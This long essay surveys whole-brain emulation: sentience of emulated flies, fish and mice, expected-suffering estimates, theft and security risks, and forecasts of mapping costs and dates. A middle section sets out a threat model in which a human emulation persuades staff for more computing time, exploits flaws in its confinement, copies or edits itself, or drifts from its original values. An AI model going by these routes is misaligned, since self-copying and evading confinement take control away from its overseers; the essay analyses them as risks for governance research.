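Some experiments also suggest that flies may be conscious. In 2022, researchers at UC San Diego put flies in a virtual-reality arena and taught them to associate an upright letter T with unpleasant heat, and an upside-down T with no heat. In the easier version, the image and the heat overlapped and ended together. In the harder one, called trace conditioning, the image disappeared 5 to 20 seconds before the heat began, so the fly had to retain some trace of it. In mammals, learning across such a gap is a sign of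 attention, working memory and conscious awareness.

It is less clear what the ability shows in a fly, which might bridge the gap between odour and punishment with a much simpler mechanism. But researchers could run the same test on a virtual fly. Minnick and colleagues trained one with a punishment that came at the same time as the odour, so it has attempted only the easier version of the test.

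Cosmos' *Insect consciousness* quotes Birch as saying that the evidence pushes people to take seriously "a realistic possibility of conscious experience being extremely widespread". In his terms, that is a reason to treat insects as sentience candidates, which is much weaker than concluding that they feel.

The theories disagree most about the larval zebrafish. Fish have versions of the midbrain mechanisms, so they readily count as sentient under theories based on the midbrain. If sentience requires a cortex, fish are much less likely to have it. A week-old larva is also still developing, so evidence from adult fish may not apply to the animal that researchers are mapping.

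A mouse has both the midbrain and the cortex, and rules for animal research are already based on the assumption that rodents can suffer. For a mouse, a is therefore close to 1, and nearly all the remaining doubt is about the software. Suffering in the living animal is a serious concern from the fish onward, and plausibly from the fly. The worm is at most an investigation priority.

### Are today's virtual flies conscious?

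The question became public in September 2026, when the release of the male fly's wiring map prompted a wave of amateur projects. People connected the map to video games, had a virtual fly trade cryptocurrency, and put simulated flies on their computer desktops. One Reddit user suggested that they were torturing the fly. Mineault answered that "virtual fly brains are not conscious" and that nobody had uploaded a fly.

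Mineault observes that most of the demonstrations lack a full loop from the senses to movement, and that some add a trained component on top of the connectome that is so flexible that the wiring is irrelevant. Mineault also notes that connectome models leave out much of what determines how a brain works.

The first observation shows that the flies' behaviour is not evidence of a mind. It is weaker evidence that they have no mind, because a brain may not need a working loop to feel. Researchers have asked some apparently vegetative patients to imagine playing tennis for "yes" and finding their way around a house for "no", and brain scans showed clear answers from people who could not respond by moving.

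The second observation matters more, because the missing neuromodulation and background activity are serious gaps on any theory that requires the right internal organisation. A more direct test would examine the central complex, which contains the fly's internal compass. The Carboncopies Foundation has proposed checking whether a digital fly's compass behaves like a real one. A match would be evidence that the model is accurate in the structure that matters most to Birch's argument about insects.

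Suppose, for illustration, that a fly has a 20% chance of being sentient, that suitable software has a 25% chance, and that a current model has a 1% chance of copying what matters. Then P is 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. Mineault's conclusion is a sensible working assumption for these models, but the evidence doesn't justify a flat denial, and the assumption will need revisiting as m rises.

In *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*, Webb (2026) also thinks the simulated fly is unlikely to be sentient, but describes "a nagging feeling of wrongness" about the demonstrations. Sandberg's point about cruel impulses could justify some of that unease even if the fly feels nothing.

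### What changes when animals come first

Animals cannot say that they are suffering. Sandberg told Live Science that finding out whether emulations can suffer may require a human emulation, which researchers could ask whether it feels conscious or is in pain. If so, the most useful evidence would come only after years of experiments on emulated animals.

Even a human emulation's report of its own experience might settle less than Sandberg hopes. An accurate emulation would reproduce whatever makes a person say "I am in pain", so it would report pain whether or not Seth is right that only living things feel. The report would help to show that the emulation was accurate, but it could not decide between theories that predict the same words.

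Early emulations are also likely to be faulty. Gizmodo quotes the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who argued in 2003 that the first conscious machines would have severe mental deficits, experience those deficits, and have nobody to represent them on an ethics committee. Sandberg likewise expects flawed scans to produce brain-damaged emulations. If animals are emulated first, these mistakes would affect them. A fault could also create distress that no living animal has felt, for example if a badly set connection kept the fear circuits permanently active.

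In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015), Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza advise against designing AI systems whose moral status is unclear. Working up from emulating a worm's brain to emulating a human's conflicts directly with that advice, since every emulation on the way would have an unclear moral status.

Chomanski adds that emulations would be extremely vulnerable even if their builders solved these problems. He uses the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's definition, by which B is vulnerable to A if B lacks something it needs to flourish, B can get it only from A, and A is free to withhold it. An emulation meets all three conditions. Whoever controls the computer can erase the emulation, alter its mind or copy it without leaving a sign.

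Chomanski argues that whether it is acceptable to create such a being depends on how people will use their power over it. He imagines stray kittens and puppies that will die before they can experience anything, unless a genie places them with families. Accepting the genie's offer would clearly be right if everyone treated animals justly, and clearly wrong if people enjoyed hurting them. The real world is somewhere in between, so the answer depends on whether institutions give selfish people a reason to behave well.

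Chomanski prefers to protect human emulations through competition between agencies. The emulations could earn money, pay an agency to protect them, and leave if it failed them. Emulated animals could do none of this, so he suggests letting other people sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages, which would reward anyone who uncovered abuse. He admits that this would also give those people a financial interest in the abuse happening, and proposes liability insurers as a check. He thinks existing animal law is a poor model, partly because the main American statute excludes laboratory rats and mice.

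Emulating animals before humans has one advantage for the animals. Bradley and Saad observe that useful emulations are not imminent, so nobody yet has an incentive to discount their interests. *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (2018) makes a related argument for starting with insects. It argues that an accurate insect emulation might well have some form of consciousness and would give people a chance to work out ethical guidelines before anyone emulates a human.

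### Replacing living animals

Emulations might also prevent suffering. IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015), a summary of one of Sandberg's talks, describes an emulation as "the ideal lab animal", which could replace living ones in many experiments. But Sandberg acknowledges that simulations can't replace animal tests until they are accurate, and making them accurate will probably require tests on living animals. Inverse's *Brain emulations pose three massive moral questions and a scarily practical one* likewise says that developing emulation will definitely require test animals.

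Even an accurate emulation reduces expected suffering only if people don't run it too often. Suppose that a living mouse is certainly sentient, and that an experiment would be equally unpleasant for the mouse and for a sentient emulation of it. If researchers run the emulation n times for each living mouse they spare, expected suffering falls only if

n × P < 1.

The break-even point is 20 runs if P is 5%, two if P is 50%, and 1,000 if P is 0.1%. Scientists have a strong reason to use few mice when they have to breed and house each one, but not when they can restart a file. Researchers who replaced one painful experiment with 10,000 virtual repetitions would therefore need to be very sure that the software felt nothing.

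### How much suffering could copies add?

Once one mouse emulation exists, making another costs little beyond the computer to run it. Based on the memory estimate from Zanichelli and colleagues, each emulation needs 1 to 2 terabytes, which would take four to seven processors with 288 gigabytes each. A data centre with 100,000 such processors could hold roughly 14,000 to 25,000 emulated mice.

Let N be the number of copies, T the number of mouse-years that each copy lives through in one calendar year, P the probability that the copies are sentient, and d the probability that a sentient copy is in distress at any given moment. The expected amount of distress, in mouse-years, is

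D = N × T × P × d.

Every value in the table is an assumption, including the 100,000 processors used to calculate N. The last column shows how D changes when one factor varies across its range and the others stay at their central values.

| Factor | Low | Central | High | Resulting D (mouse-years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies (N) | 14,000 | 20,000 | 25,000 | 21 to 38 |
| Running time (T) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 10 to 100 |
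| Probability of sentience (P) | 0.1% | 5% | 50% | 0.6 to 300 |
| Probability of distress (d) | 1% | 10% | 50% | 3 to 150 |

The central values for N and T give 6,000 mouse-years of running time and an expected 30 mouse-years of distress. The expected distress ranges from about five mouse-days, with every factor at its low value, to 6,250 mouse-years, with every factor at its high value.

The central estimate of 5% for sentience is based on certainty that a mouse is sentient, a 25% chance that suitable software would be sentient, and a 20% chance that the model copies what matters for sentience. The last two probabilities are 2% and 5% in the low estimate, and about 70% each in the high estimate. A convinced supporter of Seth's view would choose a number below the low estimate. The range for distress, d, is a guess based on how people might use the mice. It would be near the top if they tested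 drugs for chronic pain, and near the bottom if they let the mice explore a comfortable virtual world.

The probability of sentience is the largest source of uncertainty in the estimate. Its range spans a factor of 500, compared with 50 for distress, 10 for running time and less than two for the number of copies. The average of 30 mouse-years is slightly misleading because all the copies run the same model on the same kind of hardware, so probably either all of them are sentient or none are. The central case is better described as a 95% chance of no suffering and a 5% chance of 600 mouse-years of it.

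The number of copies would matter more if the table didn't fix the number of processors. A laboratory with seven processors could run one mouse, and the other central values would then give about 13 hours of expected distress a year. The upper limit of 25,000 mice may also be too low. Copies whose connections never change could share one stored set of synapses, so each extra mouse would need memory only for its current activity. Calculating speed would then set the limit, and one processor is fast enough for at least one mouse, so the same data centre could run 100,000 mice or more if communication between the processors didn't slow them down. Mice that learned would each need their own set of synapses, because their connections would soon differ.

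Researchers have little control over whether software can feel, but they can choose how many copies to run, for how long and under what conditions. If Sandberg's precautions reduced the probability of distress from 10% to 1%, expected distress would fall from 30 mouse-years to 3, whichever theory of consciousness is correct.

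## Estimating the risks of copying, theft and loss of control

Researchers can decide how many emulated mice to run, and how to treat them, only while they control the emulation files. If someone else gets a copy, the original team's precautions no longer protect the animals in it. A stolen emulation could also endanger people if it can do something useful to the thief.

### When openness is safer

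In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) looked for features of emulation that might make it catastrophic and policies that might make it safer. Peter Eckersley was a computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and much of the paper's answer depends on computer security.

An emulation needs computing time to run. Eckersley and Sandberg consider emulation comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights over their machines, because anyone who wants a thousand copies of a skilled worker has to pay for the computers. If computing time is easy to steal, they expect emulation to destabilise relations between states. A thief could, for example, run an emulated hacker on stolen machines and have the copies break into more. If each copy captures enough machines to run *a* new copies per week, and defenders shut down a fraction *d*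 of the copies each week, the number of copies grows whenever *a* is larger than *d*.

Whether researchers should publish their methods and code also depends on security. Eckersley and Sandberg think openness makes emulation safer if people can secure the computers that run it. This is probably because many groups would then get the technology at about the same time, so none would gain a decisive lead. But if computers are deeply and unavoidably insecure, openness may be more dangerous, because it also helps attackers. They think it somewhat more likely that computers can be secured, and tentatively recommend open science and free software.

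Their recommendation depends on how confident someone is about security. Let q be the probability that people can secure the computers, G the benefit of openness if they can, and L the harm if they can't. Openness is better on average if

q > L / (G + L).

If the harm would be three times as large as the benefit, publishing everything is justified only if q is above 75%, so it is not enough to think the secure case slightly more likely than not.

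### Computer security since 2014

Eckersley sounded less hopeful about hardware a year later. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Peter Eckersley* (2015) records his belief that engineers would have to rebuild computer hardware from the ground up to make it truly secure. Hackers can exploit the information that most devices leak through their running time, power use and radio emissions. Computers also contain smaller computers whose designs from the 1980s and 1990s nobody had rigorously re-engineered to resist modern attacks.

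This does not quite contradict the 2014 paper, because engineers could avoid the problem by rebuilding the hardware. But they have not rebuilt mainstream hardware, and AI companies still choose their processors mainly for speed.

Attack tools have become easier to get. 404 Media's *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’* reports on ARTEX, an AI hacking framework used around the world. Its original author may have taken it down, but several other people are distributing it for anyone to download.

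AI can also help defenders. In 2015, Eckersley praised "fuzzers", programs that look for weaknesses by feeding a system large numbers of generated inputs. Google and Microsoft had used them very successfully, but the tools at most other institutions were far behind. This gap matters for brain emulation because much of the work takes place in universities and small non-profits, which can't spend as much on security as a large technology company.

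The evidence from 2026 is therefore closer to the insecure case than Eckersley and Sandberg hoped. It is a reason to lower q, which weakens the case for publishing a capable emulation, though it doesn't show that defence is hopeless. The case for publishing a fly's wiring diagram is different, because L is much smaller.

### How the male fly map spread

The release of the male fly map shows how quickly people can take up an open file. According to HHMI Janelia's *Release notes*, the first version went online on 5 October 2025 and version 1.0, with minor corrections, on 8 June 2026. Public interest surged only after 3 September, when Google publicised the map and Berg and colleagues published their paper in *Cell*.

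On 4 September, Evan Sinclair Smith, a graduate student in computer science at Georgia Tech, posted a video of the simulated network moving a fly in Minecraft. Ferreira (2026) reports in *A Digital Fly Brain Has Taken Over the Internet* that the video had millions of views within a day. A version that played the shooting game Doom followed on 7 September. By the next day, someone was also training the network on Super Mario 64, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. By 15 September, the simulated fly was parallel parking and trading bitcoin, and Mineault had seen a demonstration of it controlling a robot.

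Copying the map takes almost no effort. HHMI Janelia's *Download the dataset* offers the full connection graph as a single 1.1-gigabyte file, under a licence that lets anyone reuse it if they give credit. Yet the map had been public for 11 months before hobbyists took it up in large numbers, so lack of access wasn't what had held them back. Publicity clearly helped, and AI may have too, since Smith built the Minecraft fly with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A laboratory that hears nothing for months after releasing a map can't conclude that nobody will misuse it later, when it will be too late to withdraw the file.

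People also began to alter the simulated fly within days. Nico Christie, an entrepreneur and AI researcher, programmed it to be attracted to other males. *全球首个雄性果蝇完整神经连接图发布，数字果蝇进入游戏世界* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, reports that he did this by adjusting pathways linked to courtship. Whether the same change would affect a living fly this way is unknown, but Christie's experiment shows that people who download a brain model may try to change its motives as well as run it.

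The demonstrations do not show that a fly's abilities spread across the internet. Smith said that the software was not an uploaded fly but combined the wiring with rules he had designed. In the Doom version, the brightness of the screen's pixels stimulated the neurons, which is at best a crude imitation of how a fly sees. *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that developers have to choose how the neurons behave, what they sense, whether they learn and which activity counts as an action. Several projects also used trained components that could have performed the task with almost any network.

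Some evidence suggests that the fly's wiring helps with tasks no fly has faced. *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026) describes networks with the layout of the male map that learned addition and a language task. The controls had shuffled connections but kept each neuron's number of inputs and outputs. Popular AI reports that the real layout did better than the controls on both tasks, but another study found no consistent advantage on a task that turns data into short codes. Training set the strength of every connection in these networks, so any advantage came from the layout and not from anything the fly had learned.

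### How hard each brain would be to steal

A fly's wiring diagram is easy to steal and run, but neither would be easy with a human emulation. The LessWrong memo that estimated emulation's effect on AI progress also estimates that each human emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, a widely used AI chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The number depends on the chips' memory, not their speed. The high figure assumes the emulation keeps all its synapses. The low figure assumes that builders can discard most of the weakest ones, which nobody has tested in a detailed brain simulation.

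The table compares this with the fly map and the earlier memory estimate for a mouse. The copying times are for a connection of one gigabit per second.

| Brain | Data | Time to copy | H100s to run one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly (connections only) | 1.1 gigabytes | 9 seconds | Less than one |
| Mouse (without long-term learning) | 1–2 terabytes | 2–4 hours | 13–25 |
| Human (with long-term learning) | 1–3.5 petabytes | 3–11 months | 10,000–40,000 |

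A thief could shorten the last copying time by compressing the data or using a faster connection. An employee could also carry the data out on about 35 to 120 hard drives of 30 terabytes each. Either theft is possible, though the original team might notice it.

Running the stolen copy would be harder. The memo's model advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, and the chips have to exchange signals after each one. If the thief spread the emulation over hacked computers around the world, and each exchange took 20 milliseconds, it would run 200 times slower than a living brain. To run it at a useful speed, the thief would need thousands of chips in one data centre. At the memo's price of $2 per chip per hour, the computing time would be worth $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, and the chips' owner would probably notice it was missing.

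A thief could run a mouse emulation on rented chips for only $26 to $50 an hour. Emulations of animals such as mice are therefore the most practical to spread across stolen machines, though they could not organise this themselves. The shortage of large data centres gives some protection against criminals running a stolen human emulation, but none against a government or company that already owns such a centre. This protection will weaken as memory gets cheaper.

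### Fly and mouse models as robot controllers

A fly emulation could be useful for controlling small robots. In Muñoz Arias's simulations, the fly's leg reflex usually kept working when motors replaced its muscles, but the fly still couldn't walk without a ready-made controller.

The wiring seems to contribute most to coordination. *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?* measures how strongly opposing leg muscles alternate, where 1 means perfect alternation and negative scores mean they contract together. In the male map, the real wiring scored 0.31 and the best of 40 rewired networks scored about 0.15. When the researchers swapped inputs between opposing muscles, the score fell below zero, though the rhythm continued. An engineer could copy this arrangement into a robot without emulating the rest of the fly.

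The main danger from such a robot is how its owner might use it. Eckersley noted in 2015 that mounting a gun on a drone was already relatively easy, but was unsure whether the spread of drones would increase violence. A fly's flight circuits could make small drones more agile, but people can already build armed drones without them.

Accidents are a separate concern. According to Eckersley, engineers must work extraordinarily hard to be confident enough in a passenger jet's autopilot, which is fairly simple. A controller with 166,700 neurons would be much harder to check, particularly if trained components filled the gaps. If thousands of robots used copies of the same brain, they would also share its weaknesses, so a pattern of light that confused one would confuse them all. Eckersley described this trade-off for computer systems in general, where a single well-funded design can be very hard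 to break into, but anyone who manages it can break into every copy.

A mouse emulation would be less predictable because it would learn and have its own motives. A delivery robot controlled by one might hide from a loud noise or go looking for food. Its builders might not know how to remove these drives, and removing them might leave the emulation unable to control the robot well.

Neither animal could plan an escape into a computer network, because neither would know it was running on a computer. A mouse emulation would spread only if people copied it. The worst outcomes would probably come from what those people did with the copies, such as training an enlarged version of the mouse's cortex or running thousands of emulations in distress.

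### Human emulations that copy or change themselves

A human emulation would understand its situation. It could read about its own design, persuade staff to give it more computing time, or find a flaw in the software that confined it. Its builders would therefore have to treat it as a person who might disagree with them.

If an emulation could start copies of itself, its builders might stop one copy and miss the others. The copies would begin with the same goals and memories, so they might trust each other more than strangers would. But their experiences would then diverge, and they might end up competing for the same machines. An emulation is easier to confine if it can't write to its own file or start new processes, but its builders would have to maintain those limits while it had a strong reason to get around them.

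Self-modification is even more dangerous. A person who could edit their own brain might remove a fear or doubt that had kept them honest. The edited version would decide on the next change, and after several rounds nobody could assume that it still had the original person's values. According to the memo, even a perfect copy of a trustworthy person might not stay trustworthy in such strange circumstances. It also argues that developers can see more of what happens inside a language model than inside a person, and will have tested the model far more.

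A thief could also use a stolen copy to learn how to manipulate the original. They could lie to the copy, threaten it or bribe it, restarting it after each failure until something worked. The original would be likely to respond in the same way. Eckersley warned that attackers might similarly learn to manipulate AI security systems, much as con artists manipulate people.

### Emulations that drift

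A nearly accurate human emulation could be riskier than an accurate one. Like a mouse emulation with slightly wrong learning rules, it could pass every test at first, then drift from the original. It would talk like the person it was copied from and remember the same childhood, so its builders might give it responsible work before anyone noticed a change.

The memo compares the likely result to the effects of long-term drug use, where the person is still recognisable but their moods, learning and personality have changed. Its evidence is that small molecular changes already affect people noticeably. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedative, impair memory formation, and a difference of one amino acid in a single enzyme measurably affects how people think. A faulty emulation might also enter states that no living brain can reach, and nobody could predict its behaviour from experience with people.

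In the 80,000 Hours article *Whole brain emulation*, Hilton (2022) worries most about a failure that produces an AI that resembles a human but is less trustworthy and crueller. Hilton therefore supports research on how to govern emulation but is cautious about speeding up its development.

Drift would be hard to catch by comparing copies. If every copy had the same faulty rules, they might all drift in the same direction and still match one another. An emulation running at five times human speed would go through a year of drift in 73 days, so its builders would have to test it more often. They could limit the drift by returning the emulation to an earlier saved state every few days. But this would erase everything it had learned since then, and may seriously wrong it if it is conscious.

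Researchers could study drift in animal emulations first, where it matters less. They could run a mouse emulation for a simulated year and compare it with living mice of the same strain. If the emulation stayed normal, that would be evidence that its learning rules were nearly right for mice, but it would not show that subtler human traits would survive.

### Which ingredient arrives last

Emulating a person requires a scan, a model that turns the scan into activity, and enough computing power to run it. Eckersley and Sandberg argue that the danger probably depends on the order in which the research progresses. The effects would differ most in how many emulations could start at once, and of whom:

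| Last to arrive | What would probably happen |
|---|---|
| Computing power | A few slow emulations, with more and faster ones as computers improve |
| Scanning | Many copies of the first person scanned |
| A working model | Many copies of many people, if their scans are already in storage |

Eckersley and Sandberg concluded that emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. Governments and employers would have years to adapt while emulations were still rare. If scanning and modelling succeed only after computing power is plentiful, the same change could happen in months.

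They also suggested that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, though they were less confident of this and expected it to depend more on the circumstances. Scanning early could allow more emulations to exist from the start. That seems like the opposite of a gradual start, but the greater variety may make copies of one person less likely to dominate.

Computing power is already fairly plentiful. The memo uses a forecast of the world's AI chips based on manufacturing capacity, which puts the total at 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. At 10,000 to 40,000 chips each, the forecast gives the following limits:

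| End of year | H100-equivalents | Human emulations on all of them | On 1% of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18 million | 450–1,800 | 4–18 |
| 2026 | 40 million | 1,000–4,000 | 10–40 |
| 2027 | 100 million | 2,500–10,000 | 25–100 |

These totals are rough because "H100-equivalent" usually measures computing speed, while an emulation mainly needs memory. A newer chip that computes three times as fast may not have three times the memory.

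If a working human emulation appeared today, its owners could run only dozens of copies on 1% of the world's chips. The copies wouldn't be very fast either. At five times human speed, the chips would have 20 microseconds for each step. If 20,000 chips ran one copy, each would handle about 4.3 million neurons and take 11 microseconds to calculate their activity, leaving nine for communication. At ten times human speed, each step would have to finish in ten microseconds, which is less than the calculation alone takes. Adding chips would shorten the calculation, but signals would still need time to travel between them.

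At five times human speed, 10 to 40 copies would do at most 50 to 200 person-years of work in a calendar year, about as much as a medium-sized research institute. That would not overwhelm human institutions by numbers alone, but it could matter a great deal if the person copied were an exceptional hacker or weapons designer. This speed is far beyond current practice, since a 2024 simulation of 86 billion simplified neurons used 14,000 processors and ran about 120 times slower than a living brain.

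Waiting would increase the number of human emulations that could be run. If the stock of chips doubled every two years after 2027, it would reach 3.2 billion H100-equivalents by 2037. One per cent of them could run 800 to 3,200 human emulations, and all of them could run 80,000 to 320,000. Better hardware might also remove the limit on speed. Eckersley and Sandberg's argument therefore still favours an earlier arrival, although much of the slow start they hoped for has already been lost.

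The first emulations would probably be mostly copies of one person, or of very few people, because scanning would be expensive and chips would already be available. The memo estimates that scanning one human brain in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes, even after considerable improvements to current methods. If most emulations were copies of one person, any flaw in that person's emulation would be present in nearly all of them.

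## Forecasting the time between milestones

The longer the scan and the working model take, the more human emulations could run at first, because computers improve in the meantime. Most forecasters give one date per animal, but readers can check a date more easily if they know what the forecaster assumed about scanning, modelling and computing.

### Building a forecast from its parts

Suppose the scan becomes possible in year S, a good model of how neurons behave and change in year M, and enough computing power in year C. If a team then needs V years to fit the model and test it, the emulation arrives in year

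T = max(S, M, C) + V.

The date of an emulation depends on the slowest part, so progress on the others doesn't bring it forward. For a mouse, C has already passed, since a few large processors have enough memory. S depends on how much tissue microscopes can cover, and researchers can estimate this. M is much harder to estimate.

The formula also shows why forecasts tend to be too early. If each part has a 50% chance of being ready by 2035, and the three are independent, the chance that all three are ready is 12.5%. Each part would need a 79% chance for the overall chance to be even. In practice, more money or better AI would speed up several parts at once, so the true figure would be between 12.5% and 50%.

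In 2014, Sandberg used a Monte Carlo model to deal with this kind of uncertainty. Such a model repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and calculates the resulting date, producing a spread of dates. The spread is only as reliable as the ranges chosen for the inputs, and nobody has a sound basis for choosing a range for M.

One way to reach M would be to record every neuron in a mouse, but on current trends this is decades away. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* reports that researchers can record about 100 times as many neurons at once as they could 25 years ago. At that pace, they would be able to record all 70 million of a mouse's neurons around 2050, but would measure each one only twice a second. Schons thinks a mouse requires 200 measurements per neuron per second. That makes 14 billion measurements a second, 7,000 times what the largest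 recordings achieve. He estimates that capacity has grown a thousandfold in 40 years, so another factor of 7,000 would take until the late 2070s, if physics allows it.

A mouse emulation before then would have to infer most neurons' behaviour from their structure. Schons estimates that finding out whether this works would take two to ten years and $50–100 million. In October 2025 he knew of no project that was trying to find out. On that estimate, a project started in 2027 would not show whether a mouse could be emulated this way until some time between 2029 and 2037.

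### What the cost trend implies

Mapping cost has the longest record of any part of the forecast. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping one neuron, from preparing the tissue to proofreading, cost about $16,500 in 2025 dollars for the worm connectome of 1986 and costs about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. The cost halved 7.4 times in 39 years, or once every 5.3 years on average.

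The online summary of Zanichelli and colleagues projects a cost of about $1 by 2030. To fall that far from $100 in 2025, the cost would have to halve 6.6 times in five years, or once every nine months. At the historical pace, it would reach $1 around 2060.

The historical average probably understates recent progress, because Schons describes a long pause after the worm and big improvements only from the 2010s on. If the cost fell almost entirely after 2010, it has been halving about every two years and would reach $1 around 2038. Reaching $1 by 2030 would require a sudden drop, which could happen if software took over nearly all the proofreading.

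Multiplying by the number of neurons gives the cost of a whole map:

| Cost per neuron | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| $10 | $700 million | $860 billion |
| $1 | $70 million | $86 billion |
| $0.01 | $700,000 | $860 million |

Zanichelli and colleagues use budgets of $1 billion for a mouse map and $100 billion for a human one, or about $14 and $1.16 per neuron. Schons also considers a human map for $1 billion, which would require a cost of about one cent per neuron. If the cost falls to $1 per neuron in 2030, a mouse map will be cheap by the standards of big science, but a human map will still cost $86 billion.

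The table is too optimistic because it uses the same cost per mapped neuron for every species. Proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per rodent neuron, or $70 billion for a whole mouse brain. To fall from $1,000 to $1 per neuron by 2030, that cost would have to halve every six months. Larger brains also have more tissue to image per neuron. A mouse has about 22 times as much as a fly, and a human has about 50 times as much as a fly.

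The cost per neuron also depends on how many brains a laboratory maps. Schons estimates that, with minimal proofreading, a mouse project would spend $150–250 million on equipment and other infrastructure, then $30–90 million on each brain. At the midpoints of these ranges, the first mouse would cost $260 million, or $3.70 per neuron. Over ten mice, the average would fall to $1.14 per neuron without any improvement in the technology.

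An emulation also requires more than a map. Schons's budget for emulating a brain of under a million neurons includes $25 million for recording 50 brains, $50 million for mapping the same brains, and $10 million for the virtual body and experiments on neuromodulation. He enters a question mark for the additional experiments that plasticity and neuromodulation would probably need. The total of about $100 million therefore leaves out the cost of these experiments, which address the least understood parts of the work.

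### The published dates

Schons has published the most complete set of dates:

| Forecast | Fly or larval zebrafish | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schons, optimistic | 2029–2034, for about $100 million | Mid-2030s, for about $1 billion | Late 2040s, for tens of billions |
| Schons, conservative | Not given | Mid-2040s to mid-2050s | Late 2060s to late 2090s |
| Eon Systems | Announced in March 2026 | 2027 or 2028 | No calendar date, $7 million each |

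The optimistic dates assume generous funding and no major setbacks, and they are not Schons's midpoints. The mouse and human dates also assume that a small brain has been emulated first. Schons warns that costs could easily be ten times higher.

Schons estimates the time between the first mouse and human emulations by extrapolating costs. A human brain is about a thousand times larger than a mouse's. If costs fell as steadily as the cost of computing has, making up that difference would take about 20 years, but if they fell as fast as the cost of DNA sequencing, it might take less than ten. Schons calculates that a first human connectome would cost about $100 billion with today's equipment, but he expects the first human emulation to cost tens of billions. He must therefore be assuming that mapping gets considerably cheaper by the 2040s.

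The dates also depend on what counts as an emulation. Schons has in mind a model with plasticity and neuromodulation, but the minimal brain emulation requires neither. A fly model with more cell types and a few more neurons could meet the minimum well before 2029 but still be years away from his standard.

Eon's dates for the mouse are much earlier. In *Scientist/Senior Scientist* (2025), a job advertisement from July 2025, Eon Systems promised "a fully emulated digital twin of a mouse within the next two years". In March 2026, The Decoder reported that the company planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years, so the deadline had slipped from July 2027 to March 2028 in under eight months. Eon Systems' careers page, *Join Us in Mapping the Future of Intelligence*, also gives two years, but the page is undated, so it doesn't establish a deadline.

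Eon Systems has scanned 1.35 cubic millimetres of mouse brain and scans about one more cubic millimetre each month, according to its *Upload the Human*, another undated page. At that rate, scanning a brain of 500 cubic millimetres would take over 40 years. Finishing in two years would require an average rate 21 times higher, which is conceivable because Eon can build more microscopes and says its rate is rising.

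Predicting what the neurons do is a more serious obstacle. Eon reports 70% accuracy in predicting neural firing from anatomy alone and calls the remaining gap "a data problem, not a science problem". But on the page where it makes this claim, it doesn't explain what the 70% measures or whether the test used new animals. Nobody can use the figure to forecast a date without knowing how accuracy improves with more data.

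Eon's plan for humans is even harder to believe. In its second year, the company would upload people for $7 million each, taking four months per person. That price works out to less than a hundredth of a cent per neuron, over a million times cheaper than mapping a zebrafish neuron today. To scan one human brain in four months, Eon would have to cover about 300,000 cubic millimetres a month, up from its current rate of one.

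Forecasting platforms could offer an independent check, but a relevant question on Metaculus is about cost, not timing. In response to *If and when the first whole human brain is successfully emulated*, 41 forecasters estimated that an hour of the emulation's experience will cost about $5,300 to run, with a range from $90 to $236,000. The LessWrong memo's estimate of $20,000 to $80,000 per hour of running time falls within that range, but the range is too wide for this to be strong support.

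### How earlier forecasts have done

The best-known failure is the European attempt to simulate a human brain. The neuroscientist Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project in 2005 and said in a 2009 talk that a human brain could be built within ten years. According to Schons, the European Union's Human Brain Project took up related goals in 2013, with a budget of about €1 billion over a decade. It produced useful tools and data, but no emulated human brain. Blue Brain's model of rat cortex has only about 2% of a rat's neurons.

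Large amounts of funding could not make up for the missing data. When Blue Brain began, the only complete connectome was that of the worm C. elegans. Forecasters now have far better maps, but they still lack rules for how neurons change, so they could still repeat Markram's mistake.

In 2023, Byrnes wrote that it was "not crazy" to hope for a whole primate connectome in the 2020s and a human one in the 2030s. A software engineer at a Princeton connectomics laboratory replied that even a mouse connectome within a decade was somewhat optimistic. With three years of the 2020s left, nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain, so a primate connectome by 2030 is very unlikely. Byrnes explained at the time that by "not crazy" he meant only that the timeline was not completely impossible. A forecast this weak can hardly turn out wrong, so it is of little use for planning.

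Forecasters have also been too pessimistic. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds health research, estimated that a mouse connectome would take up to 17 years. It expected proofreading to cost $7–21 billion and imaging $200–300 million. PATHFINDER came two years later, and if its 84-fold gain in proofreading speed held across a whole mouse brain, proofreading would cost $83–250 million, about as much as imaging. Schons now thinks a mouse connectome could take about five years and cost $100 million, although nobody has tested this on a whole brain.

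A short-range forecast was more accurate. Schons reported that the zebrafish team expected its full connectome to be ready in 2026. The draft arrived that year with the scan and automatic tracing finished, but the proofreading was not.

Even past speed can mislead forecasts. *The Digital Brain*, from the Allen Institute, puts the pace of MICrONS at seven years for one cubic millimetre. At that pace, a whole mouse brain would take 3,500 years. Eon now scans one cubic millimetre in a month, but that excludes the recording, tracing and proofreading that took up much of the seven years.

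These cases suggest that forecasts tend to miss by years for mapping and can miss by decades for emulation. Forty years after the first worm connectome, nobody has yet faithfully emulated a worm. The worm provides the only long record of how much time can pass between a map and an emulation.

### What AI can speed up

AI helps most with the stages that happen on a computer. Schons reports that in 2022, processing a scan of a mouse brain on 1,000 graphics processors would have taken 226 years. By 2025, better algorithms and chips had cut this to one or two years.

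E11 Bio (2024) estimates that mapping a mouse connectome with the conventional approach would take five years of imaging, two years of aligning the images and tracing the neurons, and seven to 15 years of proofreading, or 14 to 22 years if the stages are done one after another. Wellcome put the proofreading at around 100,000 person-years. An 84-fold improvement would reduce that to about 1,200 person-years, which 240 people could complete during the five years of imaging.

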